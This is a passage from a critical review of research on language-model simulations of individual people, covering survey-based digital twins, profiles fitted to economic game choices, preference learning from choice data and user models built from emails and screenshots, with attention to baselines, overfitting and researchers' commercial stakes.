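*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that simulations built from interviews replicated participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves, which is the figure people usually quote from this study. This normalised accuracy is the share of answers the simulations matched (68.85%) divided by the share of their own answers the participants matched on the retest (81.25%). On the same scale, simulations built from demographics alone scored 0.71. In the revised data, giving everybody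 the most common answer to each question would score about 0.75.

The 2024 simulations used GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, and all 177 questions, including the 27 that nearly duplicate interview questions. The revision reports results for both models on the shorter list, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. All figures are normalised:

| Information about the person | 2024 version: GPT-4o, 177 questions | Revision: GPT-4o, 150 questions | Revision: Claude Opus 5.5, 150 questions |
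|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Self-description | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Interview | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Survey plus interview | – | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Dropping the near-duplicates lowered the interview figure to 0.83, and using the newer model raised it to 0.88. Other papers quote other combinations of figures. For example, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews with surveys.

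The newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o in every condition before normalisation. The interview's advantage over five demographic facts therefore hardly changed, at 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Claude Opus 5.5.

The comparison between interviews and surveys changed more. In 2024 Park and colleagues concluded that interviews were more effective and efficient than surveys, but in the revision the two are equal. The newer model cannot be the reason, because GPT-4o also does almost as well with surveys as with interviews on the shorter list. The most likely explanation is the rule for removing questions. In 2024 the researchers removed every question from the same category as the one they wanted to predict, and in the revision they removed only the question itself. The earlier test also covered only 100 participants. The 2024 rule is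 more realistic for a firm that wants to predict opinions on a subject its surveys have never covered, and for such a firm an interview may still be the better investment.

### The researchers' stake

Three of the study's researchers, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, co-founded Simile. A fourth, Robb Willer, holds equity in it, and a fifth, Jonne Kamphorst, co-founded Prior Foundry, another company that simulates populations. They declare that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, and made the revisions afterwards. Kinzinger and Hartmann date Simile's funding round to February 2026, nine months before the revised version.

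The researchers preregistered the comparison of interviews with demographics and self-descriptions, but not the survey conditions, the fine-tuned models or the measures of distortion. However, several of their later decisions made the results look less impressive. They removed near-duplicate questions, put raw accuracy ahead of the normalised figure, and reported that richer data brought no improvement in the economic games.

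The study's code is public, and academics can apply for the participants' questionnaire answers, game choices and all the simulated answers. The interview transcripts remain closed because they would be hard to anonymise. Outside researchers can therefore recompute the interview simulations' scores, but they cannot rerun them with a different model or prompt.

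## Choosing and arranging survey answers for money and risk questions

A Columbia survey history contains one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and most of those answers are probably irrelevant to any given prediction. A few answers about spending may help a model predict a purchase, for example, but they are mixed in with hundreds about empathy, values and personality. Several research groups have therefore tried to select the useful answers, or to rearrange the answers so that a model makes better use of them. The outcomes they predict concern money, risk and decisions, but most are attitudes or hypothetical choices with no money at stake.

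### Retirement attitudes from neighbouring answers

The easiest case is a question about money when the prompt already includes the person's answers to similar questions. Garzón, Baron and colleagues studied this case in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), using the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over. Most of the team work for the insurer AXA, and two also worked on the Stanford study. They simulated respondents from France, Germany and Spain twice, once from seven demographic facts and once from about 175 survey answers that included those facts. They used Qwen3-14B, a small model that runs locally, because the survey's privacy rules exclude commercial cloud models. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on other respondents' answers to each question.

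| Question | Score | Demographics | Survey answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Time horizon for saving and spending | F1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Financial risk the person would take | F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Value of €2,000 after two years at 10% interest | F1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

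The correlations are across people. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model is right when it predicts an answer with how often it predicts that answer for the people who gave it.

Survey answers improved all five predictions. On financial risk, the simulations did as well as the random forest, even though the forest was trained on other people's answers to the same question. But Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question from the history and left in closely related ones from the same part of the survey, which they acknowledge may have raised the scores. The model may therefore have predicted one financial attitude largely from another. Self-ratings of risk barely correlated with paid risk tasks in Frey and colleagues' data, so we learn very little about which lottery a person would choose from a better prediction of their stated risk tolerance.

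The correct answer to the interest question is €2,420, and the demographic simulations gave it almost every time. When given survey answers, the model made more of the mistakes that people make, such as forgetting to add interest on the first year's interest, but still far fewer than the respondents did. To match the real distribution of answers, 58% of the demographic simulations' answers would have to change, compared with 37% for the simulations that used survey answers. On the risk question, the figures are 16% and 11%, and both kinds of simulation were less cautious than the respondents.

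Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce an older study of 270 American workers, in which retirement saving depended on financial knowledge, concern for the future and risk tolerance, and on interactions among them, meaning that the effect of one trait depended on the level of another. They simulated respondents to the American General Social Survey, and only the simulations with survey answers produced statistically significant interactions. The researchers count this as a success, which seems generous because the interaction between risk tolerance and concern for the future had the wrong sign (−0.09, against 0.13 in the original) and risk tolerance on its own no longer predicted saving. The demographic simulations reproduced the relation between risk tolerance and saving exactly, at 0.16.

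### Seven answers about shopping

Saying whether you would buy a product is closer to making a choice than stating an attitude is. Twin-2K-500, the public data set behind the Columbia twins, includes 40 questions about hypothetical purchases. Each shows a product and its price, such as a box of fruit juice pouches for $9.43, and asks whether the participant would buy it. Participants answered the same questions again in a later wave of the survey.

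Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, built a procedure at the University of Chicago that searches a person's history for the answers that matter to these purchases. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the purchase questions, without anyone's answers to them, and proposes traits that might influence a purchase.
2. For each trait, it collects the person's relevant answers from the rest of the survey.
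3. A second model predicts purchases with and without those answers. The procedure keeps a trait only if its answers improve accuracy for 20 people and 20 products.
4. The procedure compares rules for combining the remaining traits, then fixes the best one for a test on 30 other people and 20 other products.

Two of the six proposed traits remained. Spending restraint is based on four answers, including whether the person has trouble limiting their spending. Brand distinctiveness is based on three, including whether the person loses interest in a brand as it becomes more common.

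With these seven answers and the rules for using them, the small OpenAI model gpt-5.4-nano predicted 62.3% of the purchase answers correctly in the first wave and 62.6% in the second. With the full transcript, it predicted 57.3% and 55.8% correctly. Three other models, including the much larger gpt-5.4, scored between 59% and 61% with the full transcript. Participants gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time, well above the accuracy of even the best of these predictions.

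The gain came from the choice of traits rather than from a shorter prompt. When Deng and colleagues substituted two traits that had failed the test in step 3, accuracy fell back to 57.1% and 55.8%, almost exactly the level of the full transcript. When the model proposed traits without seeing the purchase questions, accuracy was about 59%. So selection worked best when the model was given the purchase questions and its proposed traits were tested against real purchase answers.

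It is less clear how much of the 62% depends on the individual. Deng and colleagues also fitted decision trees to the same 20 people and 20 products, using 14 facts about each product. A tree that also had the seven answers was right 65.8% of the time. Shuffling the answers so that each person got someone else's changed none of its yes-or-no predictions, so its accuracy stayed the same. A tree with one summary score per trait was right 68.5% of the time, and 65.2% after shuffling. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing how people in general respond to these products and prices, and using the right person's scores adds about three points.

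There was no such shuffling for the language model. Its prompt also included the same instructions for everybody, such as not to assume that a person doesn't need a product just because the survey never mentions it. Some of the five-to-seven-point gain may come from those instructions rather than from the seven answers.

### Sorting the whole history into profiles

Ye, Deng and Candogan also tried rearranging the full history. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), they had a language model rewrite each transcript as three profiles. The background profile covers who the person is and what they know and believe. The decision-procedure profile describes how they reason under uncertainty, including the kinds of mistake they make on cognitive tests. The evaluation profile covers what they value: their budget, their attitudes to risk, waiting and other people's money,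 and what they said they would pay for things.

Ye and colleagues compared the profiles with the raw transcript for 100 people, using two small OpenAI models, gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-5.4-mini. Each person had 120 scored answers, 40 of them purchases and 80 from 16 experiments on cognitive biases. The profiles gave more accurate predictions than the transcript, by 1.27 percentage points with nano and 1.19 with mini. On the bias questions alone, the gains were 0.84 points with nano and 0.53 with mini, and the gain with mini could be due to chance. This implies gains of a little over two points on purchases.

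Several comparisons help explain where this small gain comes from. The three-part version did better than a free-form profile of the same length on purchases, by 2.15 points with nano and 1.38 with mini, but no better on biases. Neither deleting the headings nor letting the model speculate more freely about the person made a detectable difference.

Most of the gain came from the evaluation profile, which contains people's earlier statements about prices and budgets. Adding it to the other two profiles raised accuracy in predicting whether people would buy at a given price by 3.40 points with nano and 2.60 with mini, whereas adding the decision-procedure profile made almost no difference. Some of the gain could come from the longer prompt, because the evaluation profile wasn't compared with filler text of equal length.

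The overall gain also depends on how the tasks are weighted, because purchases make up a third of the scored answers but are only one of the 17 tasks. When Ye and colleagues weighted every task equally, the three profiles still beat the raw transcript by 1.21 points with mini, but no longer beat it with nano. Adding the evaluation profile no longer improved the overall result with either model.

The evaluation profile lowered accuracy by 7 points with nano and 11 with mini on the sunk-cost questions, which test whether people persist with something because they have already paid for it. It also lowered accuracy by 4 and 3 points on questions testing whether people judge a saving by its size or as a share of the price, but raised it by 4 and 3 points on the Allais problem, a classic test of how people choose between lotteries. Each of these tasks has only two scored answers per person, so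 the smaller changes may be noise. The drop on sunk costs is less likely to be noise because it is large in both models. A detailed account of a person's thrift may lead a model to predict the thrifty answer when the person would have kept spending.

### Biases and gambles

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, studied the same 16 bias experiments with six other models, giving them each participant's full history. Accuracy over the 17 tasks was 68% to 72%, but most of the across-person correlations were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The simulated answers also varied less than the participants' own, with predictions too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones.

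The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects found in the human sample. Many of the failures made the simulations look more rational than people:

- In the probability-matching task, the best strategy is to bet on the likelier outcome every time. About 30% of people did so, compared with all of the simulations.
- In the sunk-cost task, five of the six models reversed the human effect.
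- In the framing task, simulations from all three DeepSeek models were equally cautious whether the options described gains or losses, so the framing effect disappeared.

A long survey history therefore doesn't prevent hyper-rationality. Zhang and Ma did not vary the history in these experiments, so their results don't show whether better-chosen answers would help. Deng and colleagues tested this with nine traits selected for the bias experiments, including how people value gambles with possible gains. None of the nine detectably improved accuracy over a prompt with no personal information. The gamble trait changed accuracy by 0.4 points in one wave and 0.1 in the other, with margins of error of about two points or more.

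That test included at most 20 people and averaged over all the experiments, so a trait that helped only with lotteries would have had little effect on the result. Still, the researchers also fitted a simple decision tree to each bias question, using up to 28 of the person's earlier answers. The trees scored 74.6% at best, slightly below the 74.9% from predicting the other participants' average answer for everyone. The language model is therefore probably not the only obstacle. These answers may contain little information about the biases, or the relation may be too complicated to learn from 20 people.

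### Closeness to the target

An earlier answer may help when it measures nearly the same thing as the target. This fits Zhang and Ma's personality test, which predicted people's self-reported Big Five traits from several kinds of input. The answers most relevant to those traits did nearly as well as the full history. Demographics did worse, and so did people's decisions in the bias and purchase tasks. Self-ratings of risk were likewise a poor guide to what people did in Frey and colleagues' risk tasks.

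Kinzinger and Hartmann simulated 500 members of a long-running German household panel and found that the amount of data mattered more than the selection. Going from 38 demographic items to all 766 available answers raised accuracy by about 5 points and the across-person correlation by about 0.22. Choosing the questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing at random, but that method doesn't consider which questions the model has to predict. The researchers also drew the 183 test questions at random from the same pool as the answers given to the model, so each extra batch probably included some questions closely related to the test questions. About 12% of the test questions concern income, taxes and social security, and their scores are pooled with the rest, so the improvement may have little to do with money.

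Their results on arrangement also differ from Ye and colleagues'. Models were more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a written summary, by 0.8 to 7.2 points depending on the model. Summaries can lose the strength of an answer. One respondent chose the lowest of several options, that a statement about getting annoyed did not apply to her at all, and in the summary this became only that she does not get annoyed. But in the Stanford study, replacing interviews with bullet points lowered the score by less than a point. Whether a summary helps seems to depend on whether it keeps the details relevant to the next question.

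Automatically searching for similar earlier answers brings a modest improvement. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) started with written profiles of Dutch survey respondents and added the earlier answers closest in meaning to the target questions. With GPT-5.4, this raised exact matches from 52.1% to 53.1%, while background facts alone gave 50.7%. The histories and the test questions came from different questionnaires, so there may often have been no similar earlier answer. None of the test questions was a paid choice.

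The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) looks at willingness to accept, the payment a person would require to give something up. Rich data beyond demographics improved predictions of this amount for digital and traditional goods. Fine-tuning and retrieval, in which the model receives relevant records found by a search, improved them further, while changing the prompting strategy made little difference. Performance varied across goods. Such valuations are closer to a decision than a general attitude is, but what helps predict them may not help predict purchases. In Chapman and colleagues' sample, the price people would pay for a lottery ticket was largely unrelated to the price they would demand for one.

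Most of the successes above are predictions from closely related answers, such as a financial attitude from other financial attitudes or a personality trait from related scales. The purchase questions go further by using general statements about spending to predict decisions about products the person has not seen before in the survey. But those decisions are hypothetical, and in the decision trees the right person's data added only three points.

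A direct test of the pattern would have the model predict a person's choice between lotteries with real money at stake, using three prompts of equal length. One prompt would contain the person's stated attitudes to risk, another their choices in a different kind of gamble, and the third their earlier choices between very similar lotteries. If similarity to the predicted choice is what matters, the third prompt should give clearly more accurate predictions than the other two, as Frey and colleagues' retest results suggest.

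## Profiles fitted to a person's earlier games and lottery choices

People who are generous in one game tend to be generous in others, so a record of a person's past choices may help a model predict new ones. A researcher can put the record itself in the prompt, or only a short profile based on it. Jackson and colleagues use a profile they call a type vector, which lists a few traits with a number for each. They choose the numbers that make the model's play match the person's as closely as possible.

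### From past play to a profile

The traits are altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, each with a level from 1 to 5. A prompt might tell the model that it is a player with altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5. It contains nothing else about the person. The method works as follows:

1. List the possible profiles. Five traits at five levels give 5⁵, or 3,125. Jackson and colleagues also use every profile with only one to four of the traits, which adds another 4,650.
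2. Give GPT-4.1 each profile together with the rules of each game, and collect ten choices for every pairing.
3. For each person and each profile, measure how far the model's choices are from the person's in every game the person played. Divide each distance by the range of possible choices and average over the games.
4. Assign the person the profile with the smallest average distance.
5. To predict the person's choice in a new game, give the model that profile and the new game's rules.

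Collecting the model's choices took about 778,000 replies, but the same replies are used for everyone, so fitting one more person takes almost no extra computation. A simple search selects the profile that best fits the person's own choices, which never enter a prompt. The model only has to choose as someone with a given profile would.

Here is an invented example with two traits and two games. In the dictator game, a player gives away $20 of $100. In the bomb game there are 100 boxes, one of which contains a bomb. Players earn a point for every box they open, but nothing if the bomb is among them, so opening 50 boxes earns the most on average. Our player opens 60. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the model makes the same choice all ten times, and consider four of the 25 possible profiles:

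| Altruism, risk aversion | Model gives | Model opens | Distance in dictator game | Distance in bomb game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | $5 | 30 boxes | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 2, 2 | $25 | 55 boxes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2, 4 | $25 | 30 boxes | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 4, 2 | $50 | 55 boxes | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 |

The player gets the profile 2, 2. The model then plays a public goods game with that profile and contributes, say, $8 of its $20. If the player contributed $10, the prediction is off by 0.10. That contribution wasn't used to select the profile, so this error tests whether the profile predicts anything. The 0.05 in the table doesn't, because it is the error on choices that were used to select the profile.

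The method needs a model that translates traits into choices consistently, and GPT-4.1 mostly does. When Jackson and colleagues raised one trait at a time, its choices usually changed smoothly and in the expected direction. More altruism led it to give more in the dictator game and made little difference in the bomb game. The traits had similar effects on four other models' choices, which correlated with the effects on GPT-4.1's choices at 0.83 to 0.88 across the 50 combinations of trait and game role. The main exception was strategic sophistication, whose effects often differed between models.

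### Fit to games already played

The human choices come from MobLab, an online platform on which instructors run economic games with their classes. Jackson and colleagues had 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, most of them university students, in ten game roles. These include roles in the dictator game, the ultimatum and trust games (two roles each), the public goods game and the bomb game. Another is in the "beauty contest", where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. The other two are in games about oil production and fishing.

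Most people played only one game. To fit individuals, the researchers used the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. These people made 9,269 decisions in total, little more than five each, with one decision per role.

Without a profile, the model's choices differed from a person's by a median of 0.288 of the range. With the best one-trait profile, the median error fell to 0.132. Most of the improvement came within the first three traits, and profiles with four traits fitted slightly better than those with five. The fit varied a lot between people, and for 448 of the 1,734 people, no profile brought the average error down to 0.10.

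These errors are all in-sample, measured on the same choices used to select the profile. With 25 one-trait profiles to choose from, the closest will usually fit five choices quite well even if its trait has nothing to do with them.

Jackson and colleagues tested for this by repeating the fit with five irrelevant placebo traits, including a preference for the colour orange and the amount of milk the person takes in coffee. A single placebo trait also improved the fit substantially, because the model's play varies a little with almost any trait and the search can use that variation. Adding more placebo traits soon stopped helping. The economic traits fitted better than the placebos, so their names matter, but the fall from 0.288 to 0.132 overstates how much they tell us about a person.

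The researchers also tried the Big Five. Agreeableness gave the best fit of any single trait, perhaps because it combines elements of altruism, fairness and trust. With two or more traits, the economic ones fitted better, and four of them fitted slightly better than all five personality traits. But the search chose each person's level of agreeableness to match their play, and nobody took a personality test, so the result doesn't show whether real Big Five scores would improve a prediction. Both comparisons are also in-sample.

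### Predicting a game left out of the fit

To test the profiles properly, Jackson and colleagues left out one game at a time. They fitted each person's profile to the remaining games, at least four in each case, and predicted the missing choice with the median of the model's ten choices in that game. They compared the error with that of gradient-boosted trees, which also used the person's other games. The trees had a large advantage because they had trained on other people's choices in the missing game. The trees' mean error was 0.19.

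The table gives each error as a multiple of the trees' error, with the approximate MAE that this implies.

| Prediction | Relative error | Approximate MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Trees trained on the missing game | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Profile, best number of traits for each game | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| Profile with strategic sophistication only | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Profile with altruism and fairness | 1.27 | 0.24 |
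| Profile with altruism, trust and fairness | 1.26 | 0.24 |
| Profile with every trait except risk aversion | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| Profile with all five traits | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| Choice of a randomly drawn person | 1.43 | 0.27 |
| Random number within the range | 1.73 | 0.33 |

The researchers emphasise the relative error of 1.11 for a method meant to predict choices in the missing game without using anyone's choices in it. But they obtained that figure by choosing the best number of traits for each game after seeing the errors. Someone predicting a new game would have to settle on one set of traits beforehand. The best fixed set has a relative error of 1.24, which is still optimistic because the researchers used the same held-out errors to find it. Only the row with all five traits involves no such selection, since there is only one such set. Its error of 1.35 is about 6% lower than the error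 from copying a random person.

The held-out error also tends to rise as the profile gets longer, even though longer profiles fit the known games better up to four traits. This is typical of overfitting. With thousands of profiles to search and only four or five choices to match, the search can find a profile that fits both a person's habits and their accidental choices.

A random person's choice is also an easy baseline to beat, because that person's quirks add to the error, which a constant prediction at the middle of the distribution avoids. Predicting the median for everyone would have 71% of the random choice's error if choices follow a bell curve, and 75% if they are spread evenly over the range. Since the random choice has a relative error of 1.43, the median's would be roughly 1.01 to 1.07, better than every profile in the table. This estimate is rough because real choices cluster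 at particular values, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 1.43. But it suggests that even the trained trees may hardly improve on the median, in which case the other games contain little usable information about the missing one.

The bomb game supports the same conclusion. The best profiles contain only altruism and fairness, with a relative error of 0.97, slightly below the trees'. Altruism hardly changes how many boxes the model opens, and fairness has no obvious connection with the task. The model therefore probably opened a similar number for everybody, which works well in a game where the median player opens 49 boxes. Profiles with all five traits had a relative error of 1.68, worse than the 1.46 from copying a random person. These profiles included risk aversion, which should matter most in a gamble, but they still predicted poorly, as one might expect from the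 weak correlations between risk tasks.

If nobody has played a game, there is no median to use, so the alternative to a profile is the model's default answer. The default error of 0.288 involves no fitting, so we can compare it with the held-out errors of 0.24 to 0.26 for fixed sets of traits. The profiles probably help, though the comparison is loose because the default error is a median over people and the held-out errors are means over decisions.

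It is unclear how much of that help depends on matching each profile to its person. Giving everybody the same profile, one that made the model play like an average person, might achieve most of it. Jackson and colleagues report no test of this, and they did not swap profiles between people to see whether the error rises. They also did not compare the profiles with demographics or interviews, so their results don't show whether a record of games is better conditioning data than a self-report.

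Many of the classroom choices were unpaid as well. The researchers cite evidence that play on MobLab broadly resembles play in laboratories, but that evidence is about groups, so it is weaker support for the claim that an individual student would make the same choice with money at stake. One of the researchers, Walter Yuan, is MobLab's chief executive, and two others own stakes in the company.

### Measured traits in the ultimatum game

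A profile can also contain directly measured traits. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) simulated each of the 1,000 participants in Chapman and colleagues' data set, using all 21 behavioural indicators plus age, gender, country and the score on a short reasoning test. A second version used only six indicators, one from each of Chapman and colleagues' components.

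The simulations then played the ultimatum game with 100 coins worth 10 cents each. As responders, they all judged the same 1,000 offers, drawn from an earlier experiment with people. The researchers compared the simulated and human distributions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. A lower distance means a closer match. The table shows the distances multiplied by 100. Only figures for the same role are comparable.

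| Model and role | No indicators | 6 indicators | 21 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

For responders, the better of the two profiles reduced the distance by 58% to 69%, depending on the model. Without indicators, all three models were hyper-rational, accepting almost any offer above 20 coins. With indicators, they refused more of the unfair offers, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people.

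For proposers, the reduction was between 14% and 33%. GPT-4o's most common offer rose from about 40 coins to 50. Gemini's offers, which had almost all been 40, clustered at 50 instead and were not much more varied than before.

Kitadai and colleagues attribute the difference to what each role requires. A responder judges a fixed offer, and the indicators include dislike of inequality and willingness to punish, which bear directly on that judgement. A proposer also has to guess what the other player will accept, and none of the 21 indicators measures that. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

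A larger limitation is that the indicators and the human play come from different people. Kitadai and colleagues could therefore compare only the two groups, not a simulated individual with the person it was based on. Varied profiles tend to spread out a model's answers even if each profile belongs to the wrong person. A useful check would have been to shuffle each of the 21 indicators separately across the simulations, which would keep the variety but no longer group the indicators by person.

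There is stronger evidence that group predictions can carry over to new games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built simulated players from human data on a few "seed" games and tested them on 1,500 games with different structures. On average, the simulations predicted people's first moves better than the same kind of model without the human data. They also did better than game-theoretic equilibria and a cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. This supports Jackson and colleagues' idea that a description in words can be reused across games, but the result is about how people play in general.

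### Can a model infer preferences from choices?

In the type-vector method, a search finds the profile. If a researcher instead puts the person's choices into the prompt, the model has to work out what they imply. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested this ability using simulated choosers whose preferences they had set, so they knew the right answer for every new choice.

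The choosers differ in two preferences, one of which is risk aversion. For a risk-averse person, each further dollar adds less value than the one before, and a parameter ρ sets how fast this added value declines. At ρ = 0.5, the value of an amount grows with its square root, so the person would be as happy with $3 for certain as with an even chance of $12 or nothing, which is worth $6 on average.

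A disappointment-averse person gives extra weight to the worse outcome. In the formula that Kim and colleagues use, the two weights for an even gamble are

better outcome: 1 / (2 + β); worse outcome: (1 + β) / (2 + β).

At β = 0 both weights are one half. At β = 0.5 the better outcome has a weight of 0.4 and the worse outcome 0.6, so a person who values every dollar equally would consider the lottery worth 0.4 × $12, or $4.80. A negative β gives extra weight to the better outcome, and the researchers call this elation seeking.

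Both preferences make people cautious, but in different situations. An even chance of $110 or $90 is worth about $99.75 to the risk-averse person above, for whom the small gap between the prizes hardly matters, and $98 to the disappointment-averse one. The disappointment-averse person is more cautious here, although the risk-averse person was more cautious in the first lottery. A model therefore needs to learn both preferences to predict how someone will react to a new gamble.

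Kim and colleagues give each chooser $100 to spend on two assets. A fair draw selects one asset to pay $1 per unit, and the other pays nothing. Buying the same number of units of each removes all risk. A chooser who is only risk-averse buys more of the cheaper asset as soon as the prices differ. A disappointment-averse chooser keeps buying equal numbers until one price is 1 + β times the other, or 1.5 times in the example above.

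The researchers calculated the ideal purchases for many combinations of ρ and β. They gave each model 1, 5, 25 or 125 of a chooser's purchases, without mentioning the theory, and asked what the chooser would like best at 25 new pairs of prices. They then used the recommendations to estimate which ρ and β the model had, in effect, applied.

For a chooser close to the typical participant in an earlier laboratory experiment (ρ = 0.45 and β = 0.1), GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal purchases after five examples and no better after 125. With more examples, the risk aversion implied by its recommendations moved towards the true value, but the implied disappointment aversion stayed at about zero. The same pattern held for other choosers, although GPT-5 learned risk aversion mainly when it was high. For some disappointment-averse choosers with little risk aversion, 125 examples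 led it to recommend roughly equal amounts of both assets at nearly any price.

The failure depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 improved on both preferences for most choosers. Gemini 2.5 improved mainly where disappointment aversion was strong, and for many other choosers it did worse with 125 examples than with five. Three standard machine-learning methods trained on the same purchases recovered both preferences in most cases, so the purchases contained the information that GPT-5 failed to extract. When a record of choices doesn't improve a simulation, researchers should try another model or a simple statistical method before concluding that the record is uninformative.

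The test was also easier than predicting a real person's choices, because the simulated choosers never made a mistake and the new choices differed from the old ones only in their prices. A real person's record contains errors and changes of mind, and the choice to predict often comes from a different task. GPT-5 had trouble even with 125 error-free choices, so it would probably struggle with real records too. Claude's success is weaker evidence that it would do well with them.

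### Records of real players in the prompt

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the harder task in its tests of 20 models. Each model receives a real person's choices in some MobLab games and must predict that person's first choice in another, with 750 test cases per game. Several of the researchers also worked on the type vectors.

Across the whole benchmark, which also covers surveys and other tasks, a model's accuracy about individuals did not always match its accuracy about the group. General-purpose models predicted the average better but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data reproduced more of this variation but were often worse at predicting individuals. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of giving a model a person's record in other games, because the task that omits this record is scored only on the distribution of choices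 across the group.

The evidence is stronger for a record of the same game. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used data from 42 participants, recruited at a Chinese university, who played a game much like the prisoner's dilemma against five artificial partners. Each partner was GPT-4o instructed to display one Big Five trait strongly. Each game had six rounds, and participants could talk to their partner before each round. Of the 1,260 decisions, the researchers predicted only the 1,008 from the second to the fifth game, so that every participant had an earlier game on record.

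Eight open-weight models then predicted each decision from the earlier decisions of both players, from the conversations, or from both. The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen round of cooperation as more cooperative than a randomly chosen round of defection. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. The models scored 0.80 with earlier decisions alone and 0.70 with conversations alone. Adding the conversations to the earlier decisions brought no detectable gain, with a score of 0.79.

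Part of the reason is that people's announcements were a poor guide to their choices. In these games, 96% of the stated decisions were to cooperate, and the participant then defected after 28% of them. The models gave the statements too much weight. Adding the conversation to the record of the current game raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.95 where participants kept their word but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.17 where they broke it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy on rounds with a statement rose only from 0.73 to 0.74.

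The models had particular trouble when participants' statements departed from their behaviour. Participants who announced a move they had not yet made in that game followed through 40% of the time. The models estimated the chance of this at 13% when given only the record of participants' behaviour, and at 69% when also given the conversation.

The 0.80 reflects the course of the game as well as differences between people. The record includes the partner's moves, and a player who has just been betrayed may defect in the next round whatever their character. But the models largely missed how the partner's personality affected people. Participants cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable partner and 54.5% with the extraverted one, while the models, even with all the decisions and conversations, predicted 64.5% and 63.1%.

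## Records of everyday behaviour: computer use and shopping

Almost everyone with a phone or a computer leaves a long record of what they do on it, while hardly anyone has a record of their choices in past dictator games. Park and colleagues propose adding records of phone and computer use to self-reports, because interviews and survey answers had brought their simulations no closer to people's choices in the games. They cite earlier work as suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can "predict their later behavior accurately and with calibrated confidence".

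But in the work they cite, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues had a model write statements about people and asked those people whether the statements were true. The study did not test predictions of later behaviour. Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein worked on both studies.

### Statements about a person

The system reads a person's emails or screenshots in order and writes short statements about them, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. It then finds related earlier statements and revises them. In one of the researchers' examples, the system has recorded with a confidence of 6 that someone looks at ice cream recipes while writing. When the person sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system changes the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract them, and raises the confidence to 10.

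Shaikh and colleagues tested this on the last 200 emails in the main inboxes of 18 people. Each person judged ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They judged 76% of the full system's statements to be true. In a second test, the system processed screenshots from five people's computers over five days, and 79% of its statements were true.

The only baselines were the cut-down versions. Without the search and the revision, 74% of the statements were still true, so most of the accuracy came from having a capable model read the emails. Some statements, such as that the person values their privacy, would also be true of many people, so it would have been useful to show participants statements about somebody else as a check.

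The researchers measured calibration, which is how well the stated confidence matches the share of statements that are true, with the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. On the emails, the full system scored 0.17, much better than the 0.36 for the version without the search but only slightly better than the 0.18 from giving every statement a confidence of 76%. On the screenshots it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a confidence of 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much but is still poor calibration.

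Shaikh and colleagues did not compare the emails or screenshots with demographics, a survey or an interview, and their outcomes did not include games, lotteries or other paid choices.

### The next two minutes on a phone

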